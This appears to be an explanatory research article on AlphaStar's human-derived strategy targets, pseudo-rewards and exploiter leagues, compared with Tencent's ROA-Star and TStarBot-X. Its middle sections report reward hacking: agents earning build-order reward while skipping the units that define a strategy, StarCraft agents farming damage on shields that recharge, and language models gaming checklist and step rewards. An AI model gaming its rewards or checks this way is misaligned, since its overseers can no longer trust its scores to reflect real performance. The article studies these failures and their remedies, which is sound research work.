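The ladder was a more independent check because Blizzard's matchmaking system chose the opponents, who could time their attacks and place their buildings however they liked.

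### Why did AlphaStar play people without a target?

Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar had no *z* on the ladder but don't explain why. The most likely reason is that a target fixed before the game doesn't change in response to the opponent's play. An agent could depart from its target later, but its training had discouraged this. It also had nothing to gain from following the target on the ladder, where there were no pseudo-rewards.

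Suppose an agent knows two strategies and its opponents use two openings equally often. Each strategy wins 70% of games against one opening and 40% against the other. If the agent receives one of the strategies at random as a target, it wins 55% of its games. If it can instead scout first, and so picks the better strategy 80% of the time, it wins

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64

or 64%. An agent that is free to choose but doesn't scout will be right only half the time, so it wins 55%, the same as with a random target.

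AlphaStar may have been closer to the agent that doesn't scout. After watching the ladder replays, Huang and colleagues concluded that it rarely scouted effectively and didn't know what its opponents were currently doing. Without a *z*, it was free to respond to the opponent, but it often lacked the information to do so.

Tencent's researchers, by contrast, gave TStarBot-X a *z* in about half of its games against people. They used only the 25 targets that ranked highest for the agent, which presumably excluded the weakest plans. Varying the opening also made more sense in their test than on the ladder, because each person played at least three games in a row against the agent and could have learned to expect a repeated opening.

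TStarBot-X won 35 of its 36 games against two Master and two Grandmaster players. Because it lost only once, the results can't show whether it played better with or without a *z*. They also somewhat overstate its strength, because everyone had to play Zerg and neither Master player specialised in it.

Even on the ladder, opponents who recognized AlphaStar could have exploited its predictability. DeepMind stopped testing an earlier version while its rating was still rising, because it had lost its anonymity after 50 games. For the final test, the team spread the games over several accounts to make AlphaStar harder to identify. Giving it a different *z* in each game might also have helped, but it would have had to play some weaker strategies.

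### Cannon rushes on the ladder

The ladder games are also a check on DeepMind's internal tests. According to Liu's notes, AlphaStar lost seven of the nine games with early Photon Cannons. Only Protoss players can build them, so the fairest comparison is with AlphaStar's other games against Protoss. Vinyals and colleagues give the results for each pair of races.

| AlphaStar's race | Games against Protoss | Losses |
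|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 14 | 3 |
| Terran | 8 | 4 |
| Zerg | 14 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 13 |

AlphaStar therefore lost seven of the nine games with early Cannons (78%), but only six of the other 27 (22%). If Cannons made no difference, at least seven of the 13 losses would fall in those nine games only about once in 200 times. This probably overstates the evidence a little, because people identified Cannons as a possible weakness only after watching the replays. But the gap is large enough to suggest that AlphaStar had a real problem with them.

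Huang and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the replays but did not count games. They write that Grandmaster players "easily defeated" AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, particularly in Protoss mirror games. The weakness probably extended beyond mirror games. The final Protoss agent lost only three of them, so at least four of the seven losses in Liu's count came when AlphaStar played Terran or Zerg. Early Cannons were also not especially uncommon on the ladder, appearing in a quarter of AlphaStar's games against Protoss.

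These losses don't necessarily contradict the validation results, even though one of the 17 strategies was a cannon rush. Vinyals and colleagues report only the overall percentage of strategies beaten, so the main agents may have failed to beat the cannon rush, or may have beaten it only narrowly. An agent that won 90 of the 160 games would have passed the test, but would probably still have lost several of nine games on the ladder.

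The validation agent may also have been easier to stop than a person. An agent that learned a simple version of the rush would give its opponents no practice against tricks such as the hidden Cannon that beat AlphaStar on the ladder. DeepMind could have narrowed down these explanations by publishing the result for each of the 17 strategies.

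## Could agents collect the pseudo-rewards without following the strategy?

Agents could earn most of the pseudo-reward for a strategy without building the units that made it work. Huang and colleagues at Tencent saw this when they rebuilt AlphaStar's method for ROA-Star, the StarCraft II system they presented at NeurIPS 2023. They report that the edit-distance reward was "easily hacked" because their agents tended to produce the common soldiers in a target build order and skip the critical items. This is reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend.

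The problem arose with targets that were hard for the agents to follow. For each of 193 *z*'s from human Protoss games, the team kept a running average of the main agent's execution deviation, the edit distance between the target build order and the one the agent carried out. The team tracked this alongside the win rate because an agent can lose with a good strategy by failing to carry it out.

### Matching 17 items out of 20

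One of the team's hard targets is a plan for attacking with Dark Templar, the invisible Protoss soldiers. Its 20 items are:

Gateway, Assimilator, Assimilator, Gateway, Cybernetics Core, Twilight Council, Adept, Adept, Adept, Adept, **Dark Shrine**, Gateway, Nexus, Shield Battery, **Dark Templar**, **Dark Templar**, Robotics Facility, Stalker, Stalker, Stalker

A player needs the Dark Shrine to produce Dark Templar. Suppose an agent builds a Stalker, an ordinary ground soldier, in place of each of the three items in bold. The edit distance is 3, so the agent matches 17 of the 20 items, or 85%. But it has no invisible soldiers, so the opponent faces an ordinary attack.

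The game's rules do little to stop an agent from collecting the pseudo-rewards without following the strategy. An agent that skips the Dark Shrine can't make the Dark Templar, but nothing else on the list requires that building.

The agent may also have a good reason to skip these three items. If each matched item is worth 0.02, an invented weight from an earlier example, the three add up to 0.06, the same reward the agent would gain by raising its win rate three percentage points. If the agent handles Dark Templar badly at first, and using them lowers its win rate by more than three points, it gets more reward by building Stalkers. It still has a strong incentive to build the other 17 items, which are worth 0.34, or 17 points of win rate.

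This weakens the case for using the pseudo-reward to help exploration. In the earlier example of an agent learning to use aircraft, the agent needed at least 0.6 extra reward to keep practising while it was losing with them. Here, the items that define the strategy provide a tenth of that. Most of the reward is for things the agent would probably have built anyway. Five of the six hard build orders that Huang and colleagues list start with the same five items, so one habitual opening earns a quarter of the match on most 20-item targets.

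### One unit counts as much as twenty

The cumulative statistics add only a small penalty for substituting Stalkers for Dark Templar. The Dark Templar build order contains 11 different kinds of item, and an agent that makes this substitution still produces nine of them. The Hamming distance rises by only 2, one for the Dark Shrine and one for the Dark Templar, because the statistics record only whether each kind of item appeared.

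An agent can also collect the reward without building as many units as the human did. Suppose a human won with 20 Void Rays, built too late to appear in the build order. The list records all 20 as a single 1, so an agent that builds one Void Ray matches the entry completely and can spend its remaining resources on ground soldiers.

Huang and colleagues don't report agents doing this, but they changed only the reward for build orders and kept the Hamming distance for the rest, so their system had the same weakness.

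### Rewarding items until the first mistake

The team's remedy has two parts, a new reward and an additional loss. The researchers used both for some of their exploiters, which also made the main agent stronger. For each game:

1. The program compares what the agent builds with the target, item by item and in order.
2. The agent earns a reward for each correct item.
3. At the first wrong item, the build-order reward stops, and the program ignores the rest of the target.
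4. The additional loss makes the agent more likely to construct the item it missed.

The next table applies both rewards to the Dark Templar build order. Each correct item is assumed to earn one point, and the AlphaStar-style reward is 20 minus the final edit distance.

| What the agent builds | AlphaStar-style reward | Reward until the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The whole target | 20 | 20 |
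| Stalkers in place of the Dark Shrine and Dark Templar | 17 | 10 |
| The target without those three items, then three more Stalkers | 15 | 10 |
| An extra Gateway in third place, then the target in order | 18 | 2 |

Under the new reward, an agent that skips the Dark Shrine loses ten points instead of three, because it gets nothing for the items that follow. At 0.02 per point, this loss is equivalent to a drop of ten percentage points in win rate. The agent can no longer make up for a missing critical item by building common ones.

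The new reward works well for teaching an exact sequence but heavily penalises reasonable variations, as the last row shows. The agent in that row builds one extra Gateway, which hardly changes the strategy, and goes on to build both the Dark Shrine and the Dark Templar. It still loses 18 of its 20 points, whereas an agent that abandons the strategy at the eleventh item keeps 10.

The pseudo-reward also creates a curriculum, in which the agent first learns the opening items and then extends the correct sequence one item at a time. But a reward can only reinforce something the agent has tried. If the agent almost never builds a Dark Shrine after its fourth Adept, it has almost no chance to learn that doing so earns a point.

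The second part of the remedy addresses this. Huang and colleagues call it a strategy-guided loss:

*L* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *e*<sup>(*i*)</sup> log π(*a*<sup>(*i*)</sup>)

The sum covers every action that constructs something. *e*<sup>(*i*)</sup> is 1 for the action that would have produced the missed item and 0 for all the others, so only one term remains:

*L* = −log π(missed item)

The loss is about 4.6 if the policy gives the Dark Shrine a probability of 1%, 2.3 at 10%, and 0.7 at 50%. Training reduces the loss by raising that probability, even if the agent has never built a Dark Shrine. This resembles imitation training, except that the correct answer comes from the target list instead of a human's action at that moment.

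The team switched the loss off for actions unrelated to production, such as moving soldiers, so it would not interfere with learning to fight. The researchers compare the whole method to Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to a promising situation and explores from there. In their method, the reward trains the agent to repeat the part of the build order it already knows, and the loss guides what it tries next.

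### Results for six build orders

Huang and colleagues trained exploiters on six hard targets, once with AlphaStar's kind of pseudo-rewards and once with the new reward and loss. They measured each item's "execution precision", which is the share of games in which the agent built that item correctly, counting only games in which it built all the earlier items correctly. The table gives the precision of the last item after 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> training steps. A Sentry is a support unit.

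| Distinctive items in the target | Last item | AlphaStar-style rewards | New reward and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photon Cannons and Void Rays | Void Ray | 0 | 0.69 |
| Disruptors | Stalker | 0 | 0.69 |
| Many Adepts, then Sentries | Sentry | 0 | 0.80 |
| Dark Shrine and Dark Templar | Stalker | 0 | 0.50 |
| One Oracle with Stalkers | Shield Battery | 0 | 0.60 |
| Two Oracles, then an Immortal | Stalker | 0 | 0.67 |

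The new method taught agents to follow all six build orders much more exactly. The researchers report that every item in them reached a precision of about one half or more.

The zeros are harder to interpret because the measure is very strict. In three of the six targets, the last item is a Stalker, which the agents surely knew how to build. A zero there probably means that the agent never got through the previous 19 items without a mistake, leaving no games to count. An agent that swaps two neighbouring items early on but does everything else correctly would also get a zero, even though it matched most of the target and built every critical unit.

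The measure also resembles the new reward. Both require the correct items in the correct order and give no credit for anything after a mistake. AlphaStar's reward allows small departures from the plan, so agents trained on it were at a disadvantage in this test. Counting the games in which each agent built at least one Dark Templar would show more directly whether it had skipped the critical units. The table supports the claim that AlphaStar-style rewards did not produce exact build orders, but the evidence that agents left out the critical items is mainly the researchers' description of what they saw.

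Nor does a precision of 0.50 mean that the agent completed the Dark Templar build order in half its games. If it got each of the first 19 items right 95% of the time, it would complete the whole list in

0.95<sup>19</sup> × 0.50 ≈ 0.19

or 19% of games.

The table also doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the loss. The team trained an agent with the new reward alone on a seventh target, an attack with Void Rays from a Stargate hidden away from the player's base, but not on these six.

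Finally, Tencent's exploiters trained for only 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> steps, which takes roughly ten hours at the team's speed of about 11,000 steps a second. AlphaStar's main agents trained for about 475 times as many steps, although they had to divide their practice among many targets. They might therefore have learned some build orders that the exploiters did not.

### What limited the harm in AlphaStar?

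The outcome reward counted in every AlphaStar game, so an agent could not do well just by collecting pseudo-rewards. An agent that replaced Dark Templar with Stalkers may have done so because it won more often that way. In that case, the main drawback was less varied training, since the agent got less practice using Dark Templar and its training opponents got less practice stopping them.

AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards also had a natural upper limit, unlike many rewards that agents have gamed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that controlled small groups of soldiers in StarCraft II battles and earned reward for damaging the enemy. Protoss units have shields that slowly recharge, so the agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for their shields to recover, and damage them again. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports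 the same trick in a battle between three Stalkers and five Zealots. The agents soon won almost every time, but later their average reward rose quickly while their win rate fell.

An AlphaStar agent could not have kept earning pseudo-rewards by repeating the same trick if those rewards depended on the change in distance to a fixed target. It could match at most 20 build-order items, and rebuilding a lost unit would not count as a new match in the cumulative statistics. It could earn some reward for carrying out only part of the strategy, but it had no reason to prolong a game it could win.

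Because each pseudo-reward was active only 25% of the time, agents had less reason to give up wins for a closer match to the human statistics, but also less reason to include the items critical to the strategy. If the agent can't tell when the build-order reward is active, the average value of the Dark Shrine and the two Dark Templar falls from 0.06 to 0.015, which is equivalent to less than one percentage point of win rate.

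Agents received no pseudo-rewards in games without a *z*. Collecting pseudo-rewards without following the strategy also could not directly raise an agent's rating in the league or on the public ladder, because both ratings depended only on wins and losses.

DeepMind did not report this failure, nor did it publish the execution deviations that would show how closely AlphaStar's main agents followed their targets. Tencent's exploiters also kept one target until their next reset, while AlphaStar's main agents drew a new one for each game. But the weakness comes from giving every item equal value, which AlphaStar's edit distance did too. AlphaStar's agents probably skipped critical items sometimes, though nobody has shown how often.

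### Recent work on intermediate rewards

Researchers have since found similar problems in language models. The closest parallel is *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), in which a model earned points for each item on a checklist for medical advice. Training raised its checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctors' criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model could miss the one decision that mattered and regain the points with easy advice. Counting a group of items only if the answer satisfied all of them, and adding conditions that cancel a group's credit, raised the second score to 36.8, still well below where it started. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that adding up rewards for each step of a mathematical solution taught models to write preliminary thoughts without solving the problem. Judging a solution by its worst step reduced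 this. Like Tencent's rule, this method prevents good steps from making up for a bad one.

Another approach is to remove the extra reward once the agent has learned from it. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a model to edit film trailers and rewarded it for individual steps as well as for the result. With a fixed weight on the step rewards, the model kept gathering material and often didn't finish, so 44.1% of its runs hit a limit, compared with 0.3% for a model rewarded only for results. Reducing the weight to zero partway through training cut the share of runs that hit the limit to 6.2% and raised the overall score from 0.334 to 0.447, slightly above the 0.413 for the model rewarded only for results.

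## What happened when exploiters received the same rewards?

After AlphaStar, researchers at Tencent gave exploiters targets based on human play and pseudo-rewards for following them. The exploiters became more varied, and the main agents that trained against them became harder to beat. How much the rewards contributed is less certain, because the researchers also changed several other things.

AlphaStar's own exploiters had no *z* and earned reward only for winning. This suited their job, since an exploiter that has found a weakness doesn't need to follow a human build order. But it also meant they had to find each weakness largely by trial and error, starting from the supervised policy.

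### Exploiters that could not catch up

Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league and ran it for ten days with only Protoss agents on one map. The exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. The researchers suggest that once the main agent is strong, an exploiter is unlikely to find a remaining weakness by searching freely through all possible strategies.

DeepMind's main exploiters had declined too, and frequent resets may be part of the reason in both leagues. A main exploiter in the ten-day copy trained for at most 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> steps before it was reset to the supervised policy. By the tenth day, the main agent had trained for about 24 times that many steps without a reset. In AlphaStar, the ratio reached about 48 by the end of the run.

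However, the copy may have exaggerated the problem, because its exploiters had only a tenth as many steps between resets as AlphaStar's. *TStarBot-X* also points out that AlphaStar's league exploiters kept improving throughout training, even though they restarted every two days on average. The exploiters that fell behind in the original league were mostly the main exploiters.

### How ROA-Star chose the targets

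In ROA-Star, Huang and colleagues narrowed the search by giving most exploiters a strategy to follow. They started with 120,938 Protoss mirror games between people, grouped the *z*'s by the edit distance between their build orders, and drew equally from each group to get 193 targets. Rare openings were therefore better represented than in AlphaStar, where a strategy's share of the targets matched its share of the replays.

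The main agent trained much as in AlphaStar, with a new target for each game except in 10% of games, when it had none. Its win rate and execution deviation for each target determined which targets the exploiters could receive. At each reset, an exploiter became one of three types.

| Type | Share | Target | Starting point | Build-order reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 20% | None | Supervised policy | None |
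| Exploitative | 30% | From the 10% with which the main agent won most often | Latest main agent | Edit distance, as in AlphaStar |
| Explorative | 50% | From the 15% that the main agent followed least closely | Supervised policy | Correct items until the first mistake |

The exploitative type had about 19 targets to choose from and the explorative type about 29. Both kept one target until their next reset, so an exploiter can spend all of 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> steps on a single target. In the same number of steps, the main agent gets only about 1.9 million with each of its 193 targets, so the exploiter gets over 200 times as much practice with its target.

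An exploitative exploiter uses this practice to improve a strategy that already works. It starts as a copy of the main agent, so it is already as strong and can concentrate on details such as controlling its army. It may then beat the main agent using the same strategy.

An explorative exploiter instead learns a strategy that the main agent has rarely used and so may be unable to counter. Edit distance was a poor reward for this because agents could skip the critical items, so the team gave these exploiters the stricter reward and an additional loss.

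Pseudo-rewards could still make an exploiter win less often, and the main agent would then play it less, because league matchmaking favours difficult opponents. The PFSP weight is (1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup>, where *x* is the main agent's win rate against that opponent. If the main agent beats an explorative exploiter in 95% of games, the weight is 0.0025. An evenly matched exploiter has a weight of 0.25, so the main agent would play it 100 times as often. An unusual strategy therefore adds little to the main agent's training unless the exploiter also plays it well.

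### The five-day comparison

To test the design, Huang and colleagues trained several leagues for five days each with the same computing power. In one league, exploiters received a random target with AlphaStar's kind of pseudo-rewards 80% of the time and no target the rest of the time. Another league used the three types in the table above.

Two more leagues included opponent modelling, which uses a network trained on human replays to estimate what the opponent is building out of sight. Agents also earn a reward for scouting that improves the estimate. One league kept AlphaStar's unconditional exploiters, and the other was the complete ROA-Star system.

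The researchers then had the main agents from all the leagues play one another, with 100 games for each pair. They recorded each five-day agent's worst-case win rate, which is its win rate against the opponent it beat least often. The results below are read in the order of the chart's legend.

| Exploiters' targets | Opponent modelling | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (copy of AlphaStar) | No | 6% |
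| Random | No | 12% |
| Selected | No | 21% |
| None | Yes | 19% |
| Selected (ROA-Star) | Yes | 50% |

The first two rows are the most direct test of giving exploiters AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards. The worst-case win rate doubled from 6% to 12%, but with 100 games per pair, that difference could easily be due to chance. So could the difference between random and selected targets. Luck in the test games is unlikely to explain the rise from 6% to 21%, but luck in training might, because the researchers report only one result for each league.

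The main agent also finished with a higher Elo rating in the league with selected targets than in the league with random targets. The main agent from a league with explorative and unconditional exploiters, but no exploitative ones, finished in between, so both new types seem to have helped. Huang and colleagues plot the ratings as curves without listing the values.

Even so, better target selection may not explain the whole advantage over random targets. The exploitative type also had a better starting point, and the explorative type had a stricter reward and an extra loss. The league without exploitative exploiters removes only the difference in starting point. Giving exploiters with random targets the same stricter reward and extra loss would have shown whether selection mattered.

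The worst-case win rate is also an imperfect measure of robustness. All the opponents were main agents, so the test included no exploiters trained to find a weakness. An agent can also have a low worst-case win rate simply because one opponent is much stronger. ROA-Star's main agent took part in the tournament and may have been the hardest opponent for several of the others.

### How varied were the exploiters?

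Huang and colleagues also measured the variety of the exploiters from the first ten days of ROA-Star and of the AlphaStar copy. Each exploiter played 100 games against the same opponent, and the researchers averaged the units and technologies it produced into a list of numbers. They converted the distance *d* between two exploiters' lists into a similarity:

*s* = *e*<sup>−*d*/3</sup>

Identical lists have a similarity of 1, and very different lists have a similarity close to 0. The diversity score is the determinant of the table of all these similarities. For just two exploiters, it is

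1 − *s*<sup>2</sup>

As the distance rises from 0.3 to 3, the similarity falls from about 0.90 to about 0.37 and the score rises from 0.18 to 0.86.

The AlphaStar copy scored 0.002 and ROA-Star scored 0.229. This is good evidence that ROA-Star's exploiters were more varied, but it doesn't mean they were more than 100 times as varied. Two nearly identical exploiters are enough to bring the score close to zero, however different the rest are. Adding an exploiter can't raise the score, and the researchers don't say how many exploiters each league had.

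Some increase was to be expected, since most of ROA-Star's exploiters had targets and earned rewards for following them. The increase suggests that the exploiters followed their targets closely enough to build different armies. This evidence is useful because AlphaStar-style rewards had failed to teach exact build orders for the hardest targets.

But ROA-Star also had opponent modelling, which could have changed what its exploiters built, since an agent that scouts more may respond to more of what it sees. The researchers give no score for a league with selected targets but no opponent modelling, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the targets. The scores also cover only the exploiters, and a varied set of opponents does not guarantee that the main agent plays many strategies.

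### Results for the complete system

ROA-Star's other results also combine the new exploiters with opponent modelling. After ten days, its main agent won 84.1% of games on average against all the agents in both leagues, compared with 70.2% for the main agent from the AlphaStar copy. Against its hardest opponent, ROA-Star's main agent won 44% of games. The copy's main agent won only 1% against its own hardest opponent, so it was far from robust.

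Huang and colleagues also calculated that if each league used its best mixture of agents, ROA-Star would score 0.78 and the copy 0.22. ROA-Star's main agent also continued to face evenly matched exploiters, while the copy's main agent faced fewer of them over time.

Opponent modelling could explain a considerable part of this. In the five-day tests, it raised the worst-case win rate from 6% to 19% without any change to the exploiters. It also raised the main agent's win rate against an opponent that specialised in Stalkers from 22% to 52%. Against three other specialised opponents, the gains were 6 to 10 percentage points.

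The researchers tested the main agent from a 50-day run against three professional Protoss players, who played 20 games each. The agent played without *z* and won 32 of the 60 games. It took an early lead against all three, but its win rate fell as they studied replays and tried new strategies. None of them found a strategy that beat it consistently.

This was a harder test of robustness than AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games, because the players could look for weaknesses and return to them. However, it covered only one race on one map and included no comparison with an agent whose exploiters had trained only to win. The researchers also attribute the agent's defence against a cannon rush to scouting and quick reactions, which opponent modelling was meant to improve.

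### Specialised exploiters in TStarBot-X

The TStarBot-X team had tried another way to make exploiters more varied three years earlier, after its small copy of AlphaStar's league settled on early attacks. The team gave exploiters different starting points by further training its supervised policy on six sets of human replays, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, such as Mutalisks or an early attack with workers.

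In the 57-day run, six of the eight exploiters used these specialised policies. A stronger KL penalty than usual kept them close to their starting points. Instead of always starting over after a reset, an exploiter could continue from an earlier one that won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, which helped it keep up.

*TStarBot-X* gives conflicting accounts of whether the specialised exploiters received pseudo-rewards. According to one passage, exploiters that start from specialised policies receive all the pseudo-rewards, with the build-order reward active 25% of the time and the others always active. According to a later passage, specialised exploiters use only the outcome reward, although they still receive a *z* from the matching set of replays.

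The difference matters because an exploiter that starts by using Mutalisks may give them up if another strategy wins more often. An active reward for matching units would discourage this, but the KL penalty would too. The exploiter might therefore have stayed with Mutalisks even without the reward.

In a one-week test, the new league produced a clearly stronger main agent than the AlphaStar copy did, and its exploiters used more kinds of units, buildings and upgrades. The two leagues as a whole were much closer in strength. This supports the idea that a main agent benefits from varied opponents even if those opponents are not much stronger.

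The test doesn't show whether pseudo-rewards caused any of this, because the new league also had specialised starting points, a different reset rule, and eight exploiters instead of four, each with half the computing power. The team's other ablations added hand-written rules for the main agent and a penalty that kept agents close to their own earlier versions, but none compared the same specialised exploiters with and without pseudo-rewards.

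TStarBot-X's design also requires more work from people than ROA-Star's. TStarBot-X needed its own set of replays and a separately trained policy for each specialty, and its researchers chose the six specialties that seemed most competitive. ROA-Star could use one supervised policy for all 193 targets, and its program updated the choice of targets as the main agent changed.

### Targets from human replays since 2025

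No StarCraft II project from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment of giving exploiters pseudo-rewards. The closest later use of human build orders is *TacticCraft* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to sort build orders from Zerg mirror games into eight tactics, then used the results to steer DI-star, an existing StarCraft II agent. *TacticCraft* left DI-star's network unchanged and trained small additional networks to adjust the agent's choices. It did not reward matching a build order, and it had no exploiters.

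Three versions of the agent won between 81% and 87% of games against the strongest built-in opponent early in training, but only 14% to 18% later. The researchers suggest that the agent was specialising in particular tactics at the expense of general strength. But the loss they publish only penalises departures from DI-star's original play, so it's unclear how the agent would learn a tactic from it. The additional training may just have made the agent worse.

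*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) trained an agent from scratch to follow commands that don't come from replays, such as training more workers or attacking. To measure a command's effect, it compared games that used the command with reference games that had the same random seed. A command to produce a heavy unit raised that unit's share of new soldiers from 0 to 100%. The agent met the attack command's goal 79% of the time in training, but its army's position was almost the same as in the reference games. An agent can therefore often meet a target that hasn't changed how it plays. Neither execution deviation nor ROA-Star's diversity score would reveal this for an individual *z*.
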